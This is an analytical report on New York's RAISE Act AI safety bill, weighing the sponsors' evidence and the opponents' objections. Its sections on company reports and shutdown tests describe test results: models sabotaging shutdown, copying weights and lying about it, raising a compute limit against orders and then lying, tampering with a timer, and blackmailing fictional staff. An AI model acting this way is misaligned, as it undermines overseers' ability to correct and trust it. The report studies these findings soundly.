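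Bommasani and colleagues stressed that "experts disagree on the probability of these risks" and called the evidence for the gravest ones "inconclusive". They were concerned about timing partly because early technical decisions about the internet persisted after their dangers became clear. On this view, lawmakers should act early because later changes are harder, whether or not a catastrophe is close.

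They too made a source's warning more urgent. In a passage that draws on Bengio's report, they wrote that some experts thought harm to society could arise "within the next few months", but the wording in the January text is "within the next few years".

The Californian report came out on 17 June 2025, five days after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, so the final text cannot have influenced the vote. The report also did not endorse the act, and it states that it argues neither for nor against any particular law. The New York sponsors left out that caveat, though a press release from the California State Senate included it.

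Even so, the report's general advice was close to what Bores had first proposed. Under the phrase "trust but verify", Bommasani and colleagues recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders check their claims, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that governments collect reports of harm. They also mentioned a New York bill that would require published safety protocols and yearly outside audits. By the time they published, New York's lawmakers had removed the audits and the bill's protection for employees. The report therefore supports the introduced bill better than the passed one, which the sponsors were defending when they quoted it.

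The same authors used tobacco and oil companies as examples of industries that concealed what they knew, as Bores had on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. They were more careful than he was, adding that they did not mean to suggest AI companies had similar motives. They also urged states to make their rules consistent to keep compliance costs down. That advice fits Hochul's later rewrite along Californian lines better than a separate New York standard.

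### Altman's warnings and the European rules

Gounardes and Bores issued the July press release in response to remarks by Altman. They quoted him as saying that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and that, although he had tried to "flash the warning lights", "the world is not taking us seriously". The sponsors replied, "Sam Altman is right: the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now."

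In the words the sponsors quoted, Altman described a danger and complained that people ignored it, but he did not call for regulation. Somebody who agreed with every word might still prefer a federal law, better defences against epidemics, or voluntary action by companies to the RAISE Act.

Altman's remarks deserve some weight as evidence of danger. He could see test results from models that the public had not yet used, and a warning about his own products invites regulation he might not want. But a company can also gain from saying how powerful its technology is, and "quite significant" is not a measurement. The published reports from OpenAI and its competitors on their tests are better evidence than his remarks.

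Three weeks later the sponsors turned from danger to whether safeguards were practical. In *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025), a press release of 21 August, they welcomed the decision of Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers to sign the EU's Code of Practice. The code sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Opponents had told the sponsors that safeguards like those in the RAISE Act were bad for business or impossible to follow. The sponsors replied that the signatures made clear "that was always a lie".

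This is a good argument against the claim that such rules are impossible to follow, because a large company with many lawyers is unlikely to agree to rules it believes it cannot follow. It is much weaker against the claim that they are bad for business. Companies often accept costly rules to keep access to a large market, and these companies had only just signed, so nobody yet knew what compliance would cost them. They also had less freedom to refuse than the word "voluntary" implies, because a developer that doesn't sign the code must still obey the AI Act.

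The European example also can't show that every duty in the New York bill was practical. The bill as passed prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a company might be able to write a safety plan for regulators in Brussels without knowing how a New York court would interpret "unreasonable". The sponsors would have had to compare the two texts duty by duty to settle this, but the press release relied on the list of signatories instead.

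## What did the company reports and tests they cited show?

By June 2025, the sponsors were supplementing expert forecasts with evidence of what particular AI models had done, most of it from the companies they wanted to regulate. On the day the bill passed, Gounardes published a press release, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), that linked to sources for its factual claims. The claim about biological weapons is fairly well supported, although Gounardes left out OpenAI's view that the risk was limited. His three examples of criminals and governments misusing AI are real, but none closely resembles the mass deaths or billion-dollar damage that the bill targeted.

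### The warning about biological weapons

Gounardes wrote that OpenAI had found its "latest model" could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. He linked to the system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI (2025) released on 16 April. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. "Latest model" was a fair description, although the card covers two models. OpenAI launched o3-pro two days before the vote, but it ran on the same underlying model as o3.

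The phrase "on the cusp" first appeared on 25 February in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. An early version of o3 powers that tool, and OpenAI repeated the passage almost word for word when it released o3 in April. Bores could therefore have read the warning before he introduced his bill in March.

The cusp in question is the "High" threshold for biological risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety plan. As BGR, a technology news site, quotes the definition, a model reaches High if novices who have "basic relevant training" could get "meaningful assistance" from it in creating a biological or chemical threat.

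Gounardes left out OpenAI's judgment, in the same card, that "this risk is limited" for experts because they already know a great deal. He also left out that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, had decided that neither model reached the High threshold, and he dropped the word "meaningfully" from the sentence about novices. He omitted one line that would have helped his case, in which OpenAI predicted that its models would cross the threshold "in the near future".

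The sponsor memorandum may have gone a little further. According to Fisher Phillips' summary, it cited warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic and others that their models were approaching critical levels of risk. That wording is fair in ordinary English, but OpenAI uses "Critical" for the level above High, and it had said only that its models were close to High.

### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI relied on four sets of questions. It wrote two of them with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy experienced in national security work on dangerous biological agents. The others came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and FutureHouse, a research laboratory.

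| Test | Human score for comparison | Result for o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on creating a biological threat (Gryphon Scientific) | None given | Versions trained to answer everything scored above 20% in every category |
| 350 questions on virology experiments that went wrong (SecureBio) | 40%, the human average | Above 40% |
| 108 questions on errors in laboratory procedures (adapted from FutureHouse) | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the experts' consensus | All below 54%, and all but one version of o3 below 42% |
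| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that usually takes hands-on experience (Gryphon Scientific) | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the consensus | Above 63%, but none above 80% |

These results are mixed. The models scored higher than most individual experts on the last test and lower than the median expert on the third. Even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored above the human average on the virology questions, so either models had been dangerous in this respect for a year or that score is a poor sign of danger. OpenAI's committee reviews the four results and decides on a rating without using a formula.

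The versions of o3 and o4-mini that OpenAI was about to release refused all the operational planning steps in the first test, so the ability that Gounardes quoted belonged to the underlying model more than to the product a customer could use. Refusals offer some protection, but users sometimes find ways around them, and a thief who stole the weights could train the model to stop refusing. The sponsors could have used the point about theft, since their bill required developers to protect their models against it.

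OpenAI also described its results as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might bring out abilities that its testers missed. But every test in the table measured answers to questions, and none involved a person attempting laboratory work, with or without a model's help.

### What happened to the biological claim after the vote

OpenAI's prediction soon came true, at least under its own rules. A week after the vote, Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach the High level. On 17 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company applied its High safeguards to this model as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice in the way the threshold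 describes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* records the same decision about the main reasoning model in the company's next release.

Journalists sometimes confused treating a model as High with showing that it is. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI had put in this class, and said this meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. OpenAI was treating the model as High but had not claimed to have shown that it could give such help.

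On 22 May, three weeks before the vote, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and other weapons, saying it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Gounardes did not mention this in June.

Anthropic's decision to add safeguards would have been stronger evidence than the phrase "on the cusp", because safeguards cost money and annoy customers, so a company has little reason to add them to a model it considers harmless. Even so, such a decision shows that a company is uncertain, and it doesn't measure how much a model helps anyone.

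To measure that, researchers have to watch people work. OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was investing in "wet lab uplift studies", which compare how well novices do harmless laboratory tasks with and without AI. Hong and colleagues ran a large study of this kind in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The novices then attempted tasks that stood in for the skills needed to work with viruses.

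About four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences weren't significant either. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

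The participants used models of roughly the same generation as o3, so the trial is the best available check on what Gounardes told New Yorkers. It suggests that novices were further from the cusp than the question sets implied, probably because knowing the right answer is only part of laboratory work. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also provides no evidence about experts, who were the subject of OpenAI's firmer claim. Later models are considerably more capable, so this result from mid-2025 is less reassuring about the models that will be in use when the law takes effect in 2027.

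### Surveillance, scams and a "global cybercrime network"

Gounardes also wrote that people had used American AI models for "citizen surveillance in China", for scams from Cambodia, and as part of a "global cybercrime network". He linked to a *New York Times* article, a threat report from OpenAI and a Microsoft blog post, all from February 2025.

The surveillance example came from OpenAI, which found that people apparently working for a Chinese security operation had asked ChatGPT to help debug and promote a monitoring tool. The tool was supposed to search social media in Western countries for posts critical of China, so "in China" describes the operators better than their targets. The tool itself seems to have run on a model from Meta. This is alarming for Chinese dissidents abroad, but OpenAI described only how the tool was built and marketed, which can't show how many people it harmed.

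In the Cambodian case, scammers used ChatGPT to translate and write messages luring people into false romances and investments. Such scams cost victims billions of dollars a year worldwide. But the case involved a single network, which OpenAI had caught, and its operators would have run scams without a chatbot.

The group Microsoft called a "global cybercrime network" had stolen customers' credentials for Microsoft's AI service, bypassed its safeguards, and resold access. Buyers used the service to make sexual images of celebrities and others without their consent. This seriously harms the people in the images, but it is a different kind of harm from the one the bill addressed.

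Gounardes' three examples do not match the bill's definition of critical harm, which covered only weapons of mass destruction and crimes that a model commits largely on its own. People directed the models in all three. Under print A, which the New York State Senate published shortly before the final version, a harm inflicted by a person would count against a developer only if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely".

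The Microsoft case comes closest to a different part of the bill, the duty to report safety incidents. These included unauthorised use of a model, but an incident also had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which fake pictures of celebrities probably would not have done.

The three cases support the claim that some people will misuse these models and that safeguards sometimes fail. Predicting catastrophe from them requires assuming that what works for small crimes will eventually work for enormous ones. That assumption may be right, but the reports Gounardes linked don't establish it.

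The o3 card contained more direct evidence on hacking, and in April 2025 that evidence was fairly reassuring. Pattern Labs, a security company, gave o3 a series of hacking challenges, and o3 solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI ran its own exercise on two simulated networks, and neither model could break through either unless testers supplied part of the solution in code.

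The sponsors were early on this point, and stronger evidence than they had cited appeared within months. In November 2025 Anthropic described a large cyberattack that it said was the first on record to run "without substantial human intervention", and blamed a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The quotation appears in Tech Brew's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025), where Bores says the attackers' targets included government institutions and chemical plants. This case fits the bill's wording far better than the ones Gounardes chose in June, because the model did most of the work itself. In 2026 models at several companies also broke into real outside systems during tests.

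### Did models refuse to be shut down?

The public case for the bill also included the claim that AI models had stopped people from switching them off. Gounardes' June release doesn't include this claim. TechRepublic's November article *New York's RAISE Act* (2025) attributes it to "one report", which it doesn't name. The wording matches a May 2025 X post by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. So this evidence, unlike most of the rest, came from outside the industry.

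Palisade told models to allow themselves to be shut down and then checked whether they did. Slashdot's *OpenAI's ChatGPT O3 Caught Sabotaging Shutdowns in Security Researcher's Test* reports that in 100 trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown 7 times, its o4-mini once, and its Codex-mini 12 times. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time, although some resisted when the researchers removed the instruction to allow shutdown. The claim that "AI models" did this is therefore true of three models, all from OpenAI, which usually complied.

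Researchers disagree about why the models resisted shutdown. Palisade first suggested that training had rewarded them more for solving problems than for obeying shutdown commands. After critics called the work flawed, Palisade published an update conceding that it had no robust explanation. It reported that models resisted more often when told that they would "never run again" after a shutdown, which looks a little like a drive to survive. It also listed ambiguous instructions as a possible cause.

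The ambiguity explanation has considerable support. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argued that the models were unsure whether finishing their task or allowing the shutdown came first, and reported that resistance disappeared once the instructions made this clear. A commenter replied that the models might recognize that avoiding shutdown is useful for many goals, but not find that reason strong enough to override a clear order. On that view, clearer wording hides the tendency without removing it. The experiments so far don't show which explanation is right, but the answer may not matter much to a legislator, because a model that ignores an order to stop is a problem if it controls something important, even if it misunderstood the order.

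The result supported the bill only indirectly, because Bores had left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The closest requirement in print A was that a developer's safety plan describe how its tests assess whether a model could "evade the control" of its developer or user.

The memorandum's claim about deception and self-replication, which Fisher Phillips dated to 2024 and attributed to Apollo Research, has a similar history. That year Apollo placed models in staged situations, some of which suggested that their developers were about to replace them. A few models tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another machine, and some of them then lied about it. No model replicated itself, because the weights and machines were fake.

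Apollo later also tested o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI summarised the results in the card that Gounardes linked. In one test, a model had a limit of 100 credits of computing power and an order not to change it. The model raised the limit to 500 and lied when an administrator asked about the change. Apollo thought it unlikely that either model would cause a catastrophe through such scheming, and its testers had strongly nudged the models to pursue their goals. The behaviour is still worth legislators' attention because it shows that a model can give a false account of what it did.

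Supporters outside the legislature described the tests less carefully. An op-ed on the website of the New York State AFL-CIO (2025), the state's union federation, claimed that AI systems in experiments "often threaten engineers and lab employees to avoid being shut down". This probably refers to tests in which Anthropic placed models in a fictional company and gave them the chance to blackmail someone there. Many models did so at high rates, which is disturbing, but the people they threatened were fictional.

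### Can lawmakers rely on what companies write about themselves?

The sponsors used the companies' own warnings to support the bill. In the July press release about Sam Altman, Gounardes and Bores wrote that he "and other AI leaders are making the case for us". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, similarly points out that developers have repeatedly described their own systems as potentially catastrophic.

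Lawyers would call this an admission against interest. People seldom invent statements that damage them, so such statements deserve more trust than boasts or excuses. The system cards deserve more of that trust than Altman's remarks because they report test results and because OpenAI later spent money on safeguards. The argument is good when applied to the biological claim.

However, a company's warning can also serve as advertising, as with Altman's remarks, and companies are experts on only some subjects. The memorandum cited industry admissions that federal regulation would come too late, and TechRepublic traces a warning of this kind to Anthropic. But AI companies don't have the special knowledge of Congress that they have of their own models.

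If damaging statements deserve extra trust, then reassuring ones deserve less, and "this risk is limited" is what a company would like the public to believe. A rating below High also spared OpenAI from having to prepare a separate report on its safeguards. These reasons don't quite justify Gounardes leaving the reassurance out, because he was telling readers what OpenAI had found, and that included the reassurance. He could have quoted it and explained why he gave it less weight.

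OpenAI also controls the scale on which it rates itself. In February, it wrote that a model able to help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat met its "medium" threshold. By April, it had revised the framework to include only the High and Critical levels, so the same ability no longer reached any named level. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change, but a legislator comparing the two system cards might mistake the new labels for a drop in danger.

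The larger problem is what companies choose not to publish. No law in New York required OpenAI to release its biology results or Anthropic to describe the attack it discovered. Bores told Tech Brew that the lack of a requirement in Anthropic's case was shocking and that disclosure "should be law". As long as publication is voluntary, the companies that disclose the most look the most dangerous, and a legislator who reads only what is public will worry about the wrong companies.

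Outside testers only partly solve this, because they depend on the company for access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 15 days to test early versions of o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI shared some of its internal results. METR didn't think its findings showed a significant catastrophic risk, but it caught o3 cheating in about 1% of attempts, in one case by tampering with the timer that measured its performance. It also warned that tests on a finished model can give only limited assurance of safety.

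In these documents, the companies admit to dangers but are selective about what they disclose. The admissions are evidence of danger and the gaps are a reason to require disclosure, so they support different parts of the bill. An opponent might fairly object that the sponsors would claim support either way, treating a frightening report as proof of danger and silence as proof of concealment. The best answer is to look for evidence that could have gone against the sponsors, such as the trial by Hong and colleagues, whose results partly did go against them.

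A legal duty to publish would not by itself make the documents reliable, because companies would still write them. To address this, print A required a yearly audit and made developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also banned developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents the bill required. These rules mattered more because the sponsors had just used OpenAI's frank card in a campaign to regulate it, showing companies that candour could be used against them. A company's lawyers might respond by making the next card vaguer. A ban on misleading omissions discourages that only if somebody can find out what the company left out. The auditor was best placed to do so, but lawmakers removed the audit requirement before the vote.

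## What did opponents object to, and how did the sponsors answer before the vote?

Most of the written opposition came from technology trade associations and free-market think tanks in the month before the vote. They argued that the bill's duties were vague, expensive or aimed at the wrong people, though few denied that AI could be dangerous. The opponents got some of what they wanted. By 12 June 2025, when both houses voted, the bill no longer contained two of the four duties in Bores's memorandum.

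### The coalition letter

On 12 May eight organisations and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who signed for himself, wrote to the leaders of both parties in both houses. Several of the eight, including NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, represent technology companies. The letter appears in *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also signed it.

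Their broadest objection was that the sponsors had not justified the bill. They wrote that a sweeping new regulation needs a clear goal, a policy rationale and an "affirmative case" that its benefits will exceed its costs, and that this one "comes up short on all three."

The coalition's first two criticisms were too harsh. Bores had stated a goal, to make an AI catastrophe less likely, and a rationale, that competition tempts companies to skip precautions. The coalition was right about the third. Bores had put a number on the danger, but the press accounts of his memorandum contain no estimate of how far the duties would reduce it. His answer addressed the costs instead. In a passage that AEI quotes, he wrote that the act "will not require many changes" from what most AI companies already did. The coalition called the costs "clear" but did not estimate them either.

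The signatories also questioned the exemption for Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities with state funding and a shared computing centre. They supported the project, but if models are inherently dangerous, they wrote, "then why exempt any of them?" The definitions published by the New York State Assembly exempt accredited colleges and universities, and only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research. A university that sold access to a frontier model would probably have lost the exemption.

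The coalition was right that the university exemption was inconsistent, since a dangerous model is no safer for having been trained on a campus. The best defence of the exemption is that hardly any university could spend $100 million on training compute, so it gave up very little safety and spared academics from worrying about the law. The coalition also called the exemption an implicit admission that the whole effort was unnecessary. That doesn't follow, because the inconsistency could equally be a reason to remove the exemption. Lawmakers kept it in the passed bill.

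In several places the signatories described a harsher bill than the one Bores had introduced. They warned that it might require "affirmative approval" before a company released a model, but no section required anyone's approval. They wrote that it tied fines to "personnel headcount", but the only penalty of that kind was up to $10,000 for each employee a company retaliated against. They also feared for New York's AI startups, which they counted at more than 2,000. The main duties would have applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on training compute. The 35 most valuable startups had raised about $490 million each on average, so even a company with that much funding would have had to spend about a fifth of it on training frontier models to reach the threshold.

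Their more serious objection was to liability. They wrote that developers would be liable for harm done by third parties, even through applications that other companies had built on a model. They compared this to "holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road."

Under the introduced bill, the attorney general could seek penalties when a developer broke one of the bill's duties, for instance by releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whether or not anyone got hurt. An accident alone was not grounds for a penalty. But to judge a model's risk, a developer had to consider what other people might do with it, because harm they caused counted if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely". A general-purpose model makes many things easier, so a company could reasonably want to know how much easier counted as "substantially" before it risked a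 fine.

The coalition's last major complaint was that New York would regulate developers across the country. Lawmakers later added a section limiting the bill to models with a connection to the state, but it made little practical difference. The passed bill applied to any frontier model developed, deployed or "operating in whole or in part" in New York, and MultiState expected this to create a de facto national standard (*New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, 2025). A company that sells a model over the internet can hardly avoid a state of nearly 20 million people.

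### Were there any auditors to hire?

The Consumer Technology Association, which has more than 1,200 member companies and runs the CES trade show, sent its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) on 9 June. Its most practical objection was to the yearly audit. Two of the association's vice presidents wrote that "an adequate industry of such auditors does not yet exist", and that nobody had agreed on the standards auditors should apply.

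Opponents had a point about the audit requirement. The introduced bill required auditors to follow "best practices" in a field that had few. It also required a company to hire an auditor from the day the law took effect, or ninety days after the company first qualified as a large developer, whichever was later. A company that couldn't find a competent auditor would have broken the law through no fault of its own. But few people set up as auditors of frontier models while no law requires audits. New York's lawmakers could have delayed the requirement for a year or two to give firms time to form and standards time to settle, but they dropped it instead.

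They did so on 9 June, the day the association sent its memorandum. The memorandum was about print A, and print B, which had no audit provision, came out the same day.

The association also objected to two of the bill's definitions. It argued that the term "critical harm" would leave developers with "the near-impossible task of predicting every hypothetical downstream use". But the term was narrow. Developers had to consider only weapons of mass destruction and serious crimes that a model commits more or less by itself, which is still hard but does not require predicting every use.

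The complaint about "safety incident" was partly right. The association feared that companies would have to track theoretical incidents, although an event counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. But the first kind of incident listed was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". AI agents routinely do small things that users didn't request, and a company would have had to decide within 72 hours which of them showed an increased risk of critical harm.

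### Would the bill have banned open models?

The AI Alliance (2025), a group launched by IBM and Meta that promotes open-source AI, issued a statement a day later. An open model here is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. The Consumer Technology Association had already warned that heavy compliance duties and the risk of penalties would discourage work on such models, on which many startups build their products.

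The Alliance argued that developers of open models have no control over them after release, so they cannot meet a duty to anticipate and prevent malicious use. It predicted that the bill would amount to "a de facto ban" on releasing large open models in the state. It wrote that developers would forbid New York companies to use their models, and that those companies would have to pay for what they could have had free or use outdated models.

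The Alliance seems to have been reading print B, because it objected to a test of whether a developer could "reasonably foresee and prevent" harmful uses, and lawmakers had only just added a similar test. The Alliance called these concepts "untested". Courts have been asking for well over a century whether a defendant could have foreseen an injury, but they had not applied that question to frontier models.

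The new test also helped the Alliance's members. Under print B, harm inflicted by another person counted against a developer only if the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced it through a different design, security measures or safety protocols. A developer that could not have prevented a misuse therefore had a defence, which is hard to reconcile with the Alliance's claim that the bill made developers liable "for scenarios they cannot prevent."

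The dispute depends on whether keeping the weights private is one of the precautions a reasonable developer might take. If a court said it was, a company that published the weights of a model capable of helping to build a biological weapon would be in serious legal trouble, because it could never recall them. The Alliance would call that a ban. A supporter of the bill could answer that a safety law should stop such a release, and that other open models would need only a plan and some tests. How many open models come close to being that dangerous is a factual question, and the bill gave developers little help in answering it, so a nervous legal department might well have held back a harmless model.

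The Alliance had a stronger objection to the threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold will miss more and more capable models over time. The bill partly addressed this by also covering models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. But it would still not cover a small, efficient model trained from scratch.

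This objection is in tension with the rest of the Alliance's statement. If small models can be dangerous, the obvious response is to cover more models, which an association of open-source developers would have opposed even more strongly.

### Is the model the right thing to regulate?

In an AEI article published on 11 June, Will Rinehart accepted the sponsors' aim but disputed their method. He argued that the real danger from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons lies in access to the materials, and that AI models are the wrong place to intervene. He also doubted that anyone could make a model safe, citing the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people can easily use even a "safe" model for malicious purposes. He wrote that leading companies were already relying on protections outside the model, such as content filters and real-time monitoring.

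A state can both control dangerous materials and regulate AI, and a cyberattack needs no such materials. The point about filters works better as advice to engineers than as a criticism of the bill, which did not require the model itself to be incapable of harm. The bill required "technical and organizational protocols", and a company could have met this requirement with filters and monitoring.

Rinehart also found redundancy in the bill. He asked why a developer whose model passes an independent audit must also meet a separate standard of reasonableness. One answer is that the audit was a way to check whether the company had met the standard, much as a company must keep honest accounts even though an auditor examines them. The audit requirement had, however, been removed from the bill two days before he published.

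Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X on 13 June, after both houses had voted, that the bill was too broad and posed a risk to smaller companies. Anthropic had no official position on it. Gounardes replied that the criticism was mistaken because he had designed the bill not to apply to smaller companies.

The bill's text supports Gounardes on this point. It defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A firm that spent $6 million distilling a frontier model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. But "smaller" can also mean smaller than Google, and a $10 million fine would hurt a company that has just spent its first $100 million on training far more than it would hurt a technology giant. The bill directed courts to set penalties according to the severity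 of the violation, which offers some protection to a company that makes a technical mistake.

### What lawmakers changed before the vote

The passed bill differs from the introduced bill in more ways than the sponsors' public statements suggested. Its full text appears in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

| Subject | Introduced bill | Passed bill |
|---|---|---|
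| Outside audit | Every year, with a published report | None |
| Employees who report risks | Protected from retaliation | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | 5% of compute cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Harm by another person | Counts if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely" | Counts only if three conditions are met |
| Crimes by a model | With "limited human intervention" | With "no meaningful human intervention" |
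| Companies training their first frontier model | A short safety plan before training | No plan until deployment |
| Compute cost | All computing used in training | The final training run only |
| Connection to New York | Not mentioned | Required |

The audit went because of concerns about its cost and its effectiveness, according to MultiState.

Lawmakers also cut a clause that would have made audits easier. The introduced bill required a safety plan to set out its requirements in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. The passed bill required only that the plan "enable" the developer or a third party to comply with the law. The original wording would have been just as useful to the attorney general, who still had to show in court that a company had broken its own rules, though it may have looked pointless without an auditor.

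Bores told MultiState that the section protecting employees was dropped because his office believed "most (if not all)" of the conduct in it was "already covered in the New York Labor Law."

He was largely right. Section 740 of the Labor Law protects workers, including many contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also lets them sue for lost pay, which is worth more than the $10,000 in the introduced bill. But the introduced bill also covered unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk, and it required only an "unreasonable or substantial" risk. If an engineer feared that next year's model could help terrorists, the danger would be substantial, but an employer's lawyer would argue that it was not specific, as Section 740 requires.

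The change to penalties addressed the coalition's complaint that fines based on compute cost punish the computing that drives research. The new fixed maximums were higher than the old ones for companies that had spent less than $200 million on compute, and lower for those that had spent more. Fixed maximums are also simpler to enforce. Under the introduced bill, the maximum fine would have depended on the compute cost each company reported to the attorney general every year.

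The new test for harm caused by another person did the most to address the critics' objections. A developer was responsible only if its activities were "a substantial factor" in bringing about the harm, if the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and if reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced it.

If a terrorist used a model to plan the release of a virus, the old test would be roughly whether the model had been a big help. The new test adds whether an attack of this kind was a *probable* result of releasing the model, and a company could say that terrorism is never a probable result of anything it sells. Judges might not accept so literal a reading, since it would exempt developers from most of the weapons cases the bill was written for, but the word still gave defence lawyers an argument. The passed bill also stated that private citizens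 could not sue under it and that a developer could argue that someone else was to blame.

Narrowing the definition of compute cost to the "final training run" would let a company grow larger before the law applied to it. Developers run many experiments before they train the model they mean to release, and some large runs fail. That spending would no longer count towards the $100 million.

A few changes made the bill stricter. Companies would have to test whether a model could "evade the control" of its developer or user, and whether it became more dangerous when run with more computing power. They would also have to report actual cases of critical harm, which the first version had not listed as reportable incidents. Reports would go to both the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Lawmakers also removed an exception for work that conflicted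 with a federal contract.

Of the four duties listed in the memorandum, the safety plan and the disclosure of incidents remained, but the outside review and the protection of employees did not. The ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which was not on that list, also remained.

Some official descriptions of the bill did not reflect its amendments. An Assembly press release on 13 June, the day after the vote, still described a third-party review that the amendments had removed. Gounardes left the review out of his 12 June release, but he wrote that companies would have to publish their "risk evaluations". The bill required them to publish the plan, including a description of how they test, but only to record and keep the results. Bores was more open about the cuts, and in *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025), a Capitol Pressroom radio interview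 on 24 June, he explained how the amendments had curtailed his bill.

### The Senate vote

The transcript, New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), records no debate on the RAISE Act when the Senate reached it on the afternoon of 12 June as calendar number 1889. A senator who wants to debate a bill can ask to lay it aside for later, and senators did this with several other bills that day but not with the RAISE Act. They later questioned Gounardes at length about another of his bills, a loan to the city of Dunkirk, but none asked him about AI.

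He spoke only to explain his vote, after the clerk had called the roll. He told colleagues that he was "not talking about your chatbots" but about the most expensive systems in development, which even their makers did not fully understand. He said that no law required those makers to have a safety plan and that this bill would be the first in the country to do so, though California ended up enacting such a requirement first.

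As evidence, Gounardes cited the companies' own leaders, in particular an article that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published in the *New York Times* the week before. He paraphrased Amodei as saying that "we need government to require us to have a safety plan" and to help with "a pull-the-plug contingency plan". Gounardes then added, "And that's what we're doing with the RAISE Act today."

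The speech was inaccurate in two ways. Amodei had written mainly to oppose a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, and he wanted a national transparency standard instead. He supported rules of this general kind but had not endorsed New York's. The second error matters more, because Bores had deliberately left any such shutdown requirement out of the bill, and a senator who relied on the speech would have thought the bill stronger than it was.

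Gounardes also said that AI was "right now" "fully capable" of creating chemical and biological weapons. He was much more careful in his press release of the same day, which quoted OpenAI. Nothing he cited supported the claim that AI could create a weapon, which goes far beyond helping an expert to plan one.

The exaggeration probably changed nothing, because the senators had already voted. The bill passed 58 to 1, with Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat from Rochester, voting against it. He explained his votes on two other bills that day but not on this one.

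### Seat belts and airbags

"Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" Gounardes asked in the press release. "Of course not." He then asked why parents would let their children use a very powerful AI without basic safeguards.

The comparison with cars works in some respects. A buyer cannot judge in the showroom whether a car will protect its passengers, just as a user cannot tell what an AI model might do if misused, so it makes sense to put the duty on the manufacturer in both cases. The comparison also counters the coalition's use of cars to argue against liability. Carmakers do not pay for every accident, but they can still sell cars even though they must meet safety standards and can be sued over a dangerous design.

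The seat belt comparison fits this bill less well. A seat belt protects the child in the car, but the RAISE Act was meant to prevent mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, and it contained nothing about children's use of AI. A chatbot could have given a child terrible advice without triggering any of its provisions. Gounardes had set ordinary chatbots aside on the Senate floor, but in his press release he invited parents to think almost entirely about them.

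Seat belts are also a specific device, and engineers can measure how well they work by crashing cars. The bill instead required each company to choose its own precautions, write them down and carry them out, and left the attorney general to challenge unreasonable ones afterwards. A closer comparison would be a law that required carmakers to publish their crash-test plans and banned them from selling unreasonably dangerous cars, which would be a respectable law.

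### The Assembly debate

When the Assembly took up the bill, Bores answered questions, mostly from Republicans, for around 90 minutes.

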